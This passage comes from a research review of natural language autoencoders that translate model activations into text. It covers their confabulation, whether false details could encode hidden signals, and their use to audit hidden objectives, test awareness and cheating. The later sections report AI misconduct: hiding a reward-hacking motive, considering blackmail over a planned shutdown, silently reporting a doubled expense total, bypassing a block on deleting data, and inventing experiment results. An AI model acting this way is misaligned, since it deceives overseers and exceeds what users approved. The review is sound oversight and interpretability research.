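Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. They also found that the quality of the writing steadily declined.

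Later results were worse. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, false and unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose. An index combining the share of such claims with the number of writing defects had a correlation with FVE of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These figures show that training by this method fails to reduce confabulation, but not that better reconstruction causes it, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

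Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions either contradicted the text or had no support in it. This standard is strict and may count a correct statement about what the model expects next as unsupported. The rates also aren't directly comparable with those in Anthropic's study of Claude, which used a different judge and different target models. But the claims that failed made up more than half of the tokens in the descriptions, so it is unsafe to trust any one sentence without checking it.

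### Whether a false detail can work as a code

A paraphrase or a French translation keeps names, numbers and other details, including invented ones. If the verbalizer names one Korean king for one kind of state and another for a different kind, the distinction survives all three tests that caused only small drops. This is ARC's objection to rewording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not examine whether confabulations encode such distinctions, so what follows is an inference from published results.

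False details can clearly help the reconstructor. Related false claims matter more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones, and removing contradictions lowers FVE. Šekrst and Geld explain that the loss allows this because a description has to identify which activation it came from but doesn't have to be true. They imagine a description of an activation that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". If a second clause claims that the model is deciding to soften bad news, the reconstruction score depends only on how that clause changes the reconstructor's guess, so a false clause that changes the guess in the same way scores just as well.

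Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers varied the warm start of NLAs. The NLAs reached similar reconstruction accuracy even though their descriptions differed in plausibility, so implausible text can evidently carry much of the information that plausible text does.

A false detail may carry information in two ways. The first is loose association. If the text is about a Korean dynasty and the verbalizer invents a king from it, the name moves the reconstruction towards activations for Korean history. Any other king from that dynasty might work about as well. A reader who ignores the name and keeps the theme gets roughly the same information as the reconstructor, so little is hidden from them. The second is an arbitrary code, where one king means that a date comes next and another means that a quotation does, and no reader could work this out from what the words mean.

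The deletion results fit the first explanation better. An arbitrary code could use unrelated claims as easily as related ones, because its words would be only symbols. If the reconstructor mainly uses the words' ordinary associations, related claims should matter more. Šekrst and Geld similarly conclude that the order of the results reflects how close a claim's wording is to the right region, not whether the claim is true.

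Lek and colleagues also gave descriptions to a separate language model that took no part in the training and asked it questions about the original text. Some questions concerned pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The researchers compared the probability that this model answered correctly when given the matching description with the probability when given the description of the other sentence. After the warm start, the first probability was typically about two to three times the second. Within a few hundred training steps, it was about three to eleven times the second. The separate model had no chance to learn a private convention, so at least part of what training added was information that another model could use.

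Neither result rules out an arbitrary code that operates alongside the ordinary associations. Even when an outside reader gets more from a description, the reconstructor can get more still. Some cases also fall between the two explanations. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A single description from the NLA for Qwen gave his name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These names contradict one another, and a person would come away with three false names. But "Gellell" and "Ellzell" both share letters with "Grizzell", and a reconstructor might combine them into a fair approximation of how the model represents that name. Editing the description to remove the contradiction would also remove some of these clues.

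*Train the Model, Not the Reader* also found, in artificial tests, that reconstruction depended on false wording. False details in NLA descriptions therefore probably carry information that survives paraphrase, but the evidence so far favours loose association over an arbitrary code as the explanation.

Swapping details would be a more direct test than rewording. Researchers could replace an invented king with another king from the same dynasty and give the new description to the reconstructor. If FVE stayed the same, the reconstructor was using only the theme the name conveyed. If FVE fell, the particular name mattered, and the researchers could check whether an outside reader could get the same information from it. If the name was part of the arbitrary code, the swap would lower FVE a lot but make no difference to the outside reader.

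### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstruction loss, which can fail to reward some true information. Suppose an activation points in one of four equally likely directions: right, left, up or down. The true description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average of right and left is zero, so the description doesn't help the reconstructor choose a best guess. If every guess must have length 1, the expected squared error is 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer therefore gains nothing by being partly informative, and may do better by committing to a detail.

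Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is about equally close to "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose "right", which reduces the error. The verbalizer is rewarded across many levels of noise, so a description can help by ruling out some possibilities even when it doesn't identify one.

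This reduced confabulation in all three models:

| Model | Training | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 |

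The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text, but most claims still failed the check. The new reward removes one reason to invent details, but Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't require the text to be true either.

Bazzani and Mossing reward accuracy directly. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the text and several continuations written by the target model, and scores each description from 1 to 9 for how well its claims match them. They add this score to the reconstruction reward, weighted to account for about half of the variation in reward. When they did this for only the last 50 of 550 training steps, claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that they had artificially added to the activations.

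Applying the same kind of pressure throughout training led the verbalizer to avoid false claims mostly by becoming vague. For example, one passage announced an event for students of Korean and mentioned gift cards from Cornell. The standard NLA wrongly attributed it to student groups at Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA with constant supervision described an academic event, "likely university setting". Bazzani and Mossing count this vagueness as a failure because the descriptions had not become more informative.

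The vaguer answer, "university", is more accurate than "Berkeley" if the activation represents a university but not which one. Vague descriptions also leave less room for a code, since a verbalizer that never names a university can't use the choice of name as a signal. But a judge working only from the text can't tell whether the verbalizer left out a name because the activation doesn't contain it or to avoid a penalty.

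The judge also cannot check descriptions of the model's own thinking. Bazzani and Mossing instruct it to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state. A fact-checking reward can therefore remove false details from statements about the text, but it leaves statements about what the model believes or intends, which someone investigating a model most wants to trust, as free to vary as before. If the reconstructor can use those statements, training still rewards putting information in them.

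## Whether language descriptions reveal what a model knows

Nobody can check a description of a model's beliefs by rereading the text the model was processing, so researchers have tested NLAs on models in which they had hidden something themselves, and in situations where they could predict how a belief should change. As in ELK, the aim is to learn something the model's own output leaves out.

### Secret words and unstated attributes

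Before NLAs, researchers often looked for hidden knowledge with probes, small classifiers trained to detect one property from a model's activations. In 2023, for example, researchers trained "quirky" language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes usually still recovered the right answer from the activations. But a probe detects only the property it was trained on, and someone has to supply labelled examples to train it.

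Taboo models, which Cywiński and colleagues introduced in 2025, can test methods that don't start from a particular question. Each model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for twelve of these models, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". The researchers used NLAs trained on the original models, which had no secret word, without adapting them. The descriptions still named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. Such transfer is useful to auditors, who may not be able to train a new NLA for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that NLAs lose little FVE on lightly retrained versions of their target models.

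The usual objection to such results is that the description may only restate the text, a problem called text inversion. If a Taboo model has already hinted that its word orbits the Earth, anyone could guess "moon" from the hint. Bazzani and Mossing avoid much of this problem by describing the activation at the start of the model's reply, before the model has written a hint in that reply. A judge reads the description and makes three guesses at the word. Someone with only the prompt could not tell a "moon" model from a "ship" model at that point, so a correct guess has to come from the activation. Their NLA kept improving at this task for most of its training.

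They also tested knowledge that nobody had planted. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B blog posts, extracts from old books and English essays by writers with nine different native languages, then asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. For almost all 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. Its activations evidently contained information that it did not use when asked directly.

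This is a form of latent knowledge, but an easier one than in ELK, where the predictor knows more than the people reading its answers. Here, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a more capable reader could find the same information without an NLA. The results for books also got worse later in training.

NLAs were less useful for explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen chose the marked option, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the mistake. A judge tried to tell from the NLA description whether it had. The judge's score did not improve after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method helped much. The activations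 may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment in which several methods for reading activations, including NLAs, predicted the effect of changing the prompt no better than reading the transcript alone.

### Descriptions compared with a stated verdict

In July 2026, researchers used NLAs to get better answers from monitors, which are models that check other models' work. The monitors, all fairly small open models, were asked whether an AI agent had cheated on a coding task, for example by writing a file that satisfied the grader without doing the work. The researchers compared each monitor's yes-or-no verdict with an NLA description of its activations as it gave the verdict. On most sets of transcripts, the descriptions identified cheating more accurately than the verdicts did. But probes did best overall,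 and the monitors' written reasoning caught more of the cheating than the descriptions did.

The comparison shows that a monitor can hold more information than its verdict conveys, but it is weaker evidence that a person could read this information. In the main comparisons, a word-counting program trained on labelled examples classified the descriptions. Such a program can use any word that is more common when an agent cheats, whatever the word means. Without such training, a small language model that read descriptions from points throughout the transcript did little better than guessing, although larger models recovered more. At most of these points, the monitor's activations represented the local text, such as a list of commands, and the descriptions for a cheating agent and an honest one could be almost the same.

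The monitors were also reading about other agents, so a description of a monitor's state can reveal what the monitor noticed about an agent, but not what the agent knew.

### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs could uncover the motive behind a model's behaviour. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit mistakes in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training.

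The target model had first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so, so a user might notice chocolate in a recipe, but the model would not reveal why it was there.

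Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as the auditor and could talk to the target. In different versions of the test, it could also use an NLA, the target's training data or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE breaks an activation into features from a large learned list, and someone then has to interpret each feature. To win, the auditor had to discover that the target knew its odd habits exploited known reward-model biases, so finding the habits alone was not enough.

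Anthropic reports that auditors without the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA on the response. The descriptions referred to "known reward model biases". SAEs revealed individual habits, including the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

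This is one of the best results for NLAs, because the target was trained to hide its motive and the auditor did not have to know what to ask. But the method is unreliable, since at least 85 percent of these audits failed. NLAs did not help auditors find significantly more of the target's habits. They also made no difference when the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found them almost immediately. When the auditor could search all the training data, it tended to search the later stages, and NLAs did help.

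The grading may have favoured NLAs somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier set of grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the target's internals. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it helps the tools that supply that evidence. They checked the grader against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand, and also used these reports to adjust the rules.

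The descriptions may also include information that did not come from the activation. The NLA's own training data contained none of the invented documents, but both halves of the NLA began as copies of the target. The verbalizer therefore started with the target's knowledge of the Oxford study and might have drawn on that instead of the activation. The description would still be useful to an auditor, because the knowledge must have come from the target's weights, but it would not show that the target was representing the study internally when it added the chocolate.

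The difference between layers is some evidence that the verbalizer was not just recalling the study. The successful NLA described activations from just before the middle of the target model. Descriptions from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through included particular biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer were recalling the study, the layer should have mattered less. An auditor who chose the later layer would probably have missed the motive.

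### Whether Claude suspected a test

Safety tests are supposed to reveal how a model will behave in real use, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, and may never mention its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him and gave no sign of suspecting a test, but the NLA description of its activations included the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

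Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of test awareness in 16 sets of test transcripts. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random points in Claude's responses, and a grader checked whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if even one description referred to a test. On a sample of 186 descriptions, two of the researchers agreed with the grader 97 percent of the time.

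This rule makes false alarms likely. If each description had only a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly mentioning a test, the share of transcripts counted by mistake would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049,

or about 5 percent. Transcripts from real use are therefore an important comparison. The method found awareness in 2 of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, and both were conversations about designing tests. On ordinary conversations with users, Anthropic reports a rate below 1 percent.

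The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of the 16 sets of tests. On seven of these ten, Claude never stated a suspicion. For example, the NLA found awareness in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, and in 26 percent from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

Nobody can observe what Claude really believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as a belief should. The comparison between tests and real use was one of three such checks:

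| What the researchers changed | Expected effect on awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts compared with real use | Higher on tests | Higher on many of the tests |
| Claude's activations, towards or away from "this is a test" | Up or down | As expected on all six tests |
| Test prompts, to make them more realistic | Down | Lower or unchanged on all 11 tests |

These results are consistent with the NLA measuring a belief, but each has another possible explanation. Test questions often have a recognisable format, so an NLA that detected only the format would score higher on them and lower on the realistic versions, whether or not Claude suspected a test. One description that the grader counted as aware only noted that the task matched the format of SWE-bench. Several of the differences between the original and realistic prompts were also small enough to be due to chance.

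The change to the activations is better evidence that the NLA responds to Claude's state. The researchers recorded how the activations differed between a prompt with an announcement of a test and one without, then added or subtracted this difference while Claude responded. The measure changed even though the original question stayed the same. But because the researchers put the idea of a test directly into the activations that the NLA was reading, the result shows that the NLA can detect the idea, not that Claude's own suspicions take the same form.

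The most worrying result came from the blackmail test, where Claude stated its suspicions more often than the NLA found them, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Sampling may be part of the reason. If Claude mentions the test in 1 percent of a long response, 50 random points will miss the passage 60 percent of the time. But the descriptions did not mention a test even at points right next to Claude's own statement. An NLA can therefore miss something the model has just written, so the lack of a suspicion in its descriptions is poor evidence that the model has none.

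Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the percentages do not measure how strongly Claude believes anything, and they recommend using them only to compare conditions. They also considered asking Claude afterwards whether it had been in a test, but they prefer the NLA because Claude might answer dishonestly or work out the answer only when asked.

### Changing a description to change the answer

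If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet about the man who grabs a carrot. At the end of the first line, the NLA described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations. The difference between the two,

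Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description),

should represent the change from a rabbit to a mouse. They added this difference to Claude's real activation h at the end of the line:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change.

When the change was strong enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. But the intervention worked only about half the time. Some failures were odd lines, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. This may be because a rebuilt activation lacks much of the original's detail. Subtracting one rebuilt activation from another cancels some of the errors they share, while a replacement puts all the errors into the model. The same replacement did work in Haiku 3.5, with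 an NLA for a layer where earlier work had located the plan.

Another experiment avoids the objection that adding the idea of a mouse would make any model write about mice, whatever it had been planning. The user asked Claude for a random odd number, but hidden instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference at a single point in the instructions. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random change of the same kind.

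The edit apparently changed what Claude expected from even numbers, and Claude chose its number accordingly, so the edit did more than push Claude towards a word in the new description. This is good evidence that the reconstructor interprets "reward" and "penalty" in something like their ordinary sense. In CycleGAN, by contrast, changes to the visible map may have had little effect on the restored photograph.

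The evidence covers only the words the researchers changed, and the rest of each description could still contain mistakes or private signals. In the number experiment, small changes to the prompt altered whether Claude chose even numbers at all, and the researchers could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public service.

### Discoveries that nobody had asked about

Cunningham hoped that an agent's notes would reveal important facts without anyone thinking of the right question. NLAs have sometimes done this. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one case, Claude replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language,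 the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language Claude would use and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

In the NLA's descriptions, Claude seemed fixated on the idea that the user's real language was not English. The researchers guessed that some of Claude's training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This strongly supports the descriptions, because the training data was independent of the NLA.

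In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much internal features contribute to an answer, supported this account.

Anthropic now uses NLAs regularly when it assesses new models. Its *System Card* (2026) describes July tests of Claude Opus 5 in which a Claude-based investigator used an NLA to examine transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning. The investigator looked for places where the model's internal state seemed to differ from what the model wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model.

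In one transcript, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The NLA descriptions at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the doubled total and did not mention the overlap. In another transcript, the model was about to get around a block on deleting data, and the descriptions suggested that it believed the user had approved this, although the user had not.

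Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports similar findings. In one coding conversation, the model couldn't run code but claimed that one of its game strategies had won "in my runs". The NLA described this as an invented experiment. Bazzani and Mossing found similar signs when they gave Qwen a broken tool and it made up the missing result. For honest transcripts, only about 1 percent of descriptions wrongly suggested that something had been made up.

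Anthropic's examples are harder to assess than these controlled tests. The investigator was looking for contradictions in transcripts that already seemed suspicious, and Anthropic gives no rate of false findings for its method. Some findings also need no access to the model's internals. For example, anyone who knew the model could not run code would realise it had invented the experiment. The NLA's description adds that the model knew this, which nobody can check from the transcript.

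### Describing the text instead of the state

Much of the evidence for NLAs has the same difficulty, which resembles ELK's problem with the human simulator. The argument below is an inference from how NLAs are trained and has not been tested directly.

In the warm start, the verbalizer learns from lists that Claude wrote from the text alone. Suppose a language model reads the SmartVault's commands, and its activation represents that a thief will replace the diamond with a fake. If the commands are too complicated for Claude to follow, its list might mention a security log and a diamond that stays in place. The verbalizer would learn to write that list from an activation that also represents the theft. It would then describe what a reader would believe, with Claude in the place of the human observer.

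The KL penalty makes this habit somewhat harder to remove in later training. If the warm-started verbalizer would mention a theft in such a case only once in 1,000 descriptions, changing it to mention the theft every time gives a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Training favors that change only if the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the resulting penalty.

Reconstruction should have the opposite effect, according to Cunningham's argument that compression should produce a direct translator. But the argument has a gap for language models, because a given model computes its activations from the text alone, so two different states always come from two different texts. The verbalizer can distinguish the states by describing the texts, and the reconstructor may infer the rest of each state from the description, as it might with the question about Dallas.

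Stating a conclusion therefore helps most when it is shorter than the text behind it. If the thief's plan takes up 5,000 tokens of commands, the verbalizer can't quote them all in a 500-token description, but it can write "the diamond is a fake" in a few tokens. If one short command gives the plan away, quoting that command may work just as well, even if the owner doesn't understand it. The benefit of stating conclusions about long plans is somewhat encouraging for ELK, since plans that people can't follow are often long and complicated. But the conclusion must also make up enough of the activation to affect the score.

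Tests on earlier methods show that the concern is realistic. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined methods that use a language model to answer questions about activations. On one common kind of test, a model that received only the text did as well or better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably also score well on the five tests they used to track NLA training. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases in which the text alone would not have been enough:

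| What the NLA described | Could a reader infer it from the text? | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| A Taboo model's secret word, before any hint | No | The researchers chose the word |
| A user whose real language is Russian | Not from any obvious clue | Faulty training examples |
| Knowledge of reward-model biases | Unlikely | The researchers trained the model on them |
| Reliance on a precomputed answer | Only as a guess | Attribution graph |
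| Suspicion of a test | Often | Changes to the activations and prompts |
| Awareness of having invented an experiment | The invention, but not the awareness | None for the awareness |

The top rows show that an NLA does more than simulate a reader of the text. But in each row, the hidden fact was simple enough to state in a few words, and people could confirm it another way. None of the tests involved a fact that only the model could work out.

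An NLA's verbalizer may also infer things that the activation does not contain, because it is a full language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this especially worrying. For example, if an activation represents an artificial-looking scenario, the verbalizer might conclude that this is a test even if the target model never did. They suggest that this is less likely than with a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives one activation instead of the whole conversation. But it could still draw an obvious conclusion from that activation. A probe has much less capacity to do this, which is one reason to use probes alongside NLAs.

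Some information in a model's state may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. ARC raised a broader version of this problem with its predictor whose concepts match nothing a person would recognise. An NLA can omit such information and still score well, because its descriptions already lose a large part of the state. Nobody knows how much of the missing information is unimportant detail and how much is knowledge the verbalizer could not express.
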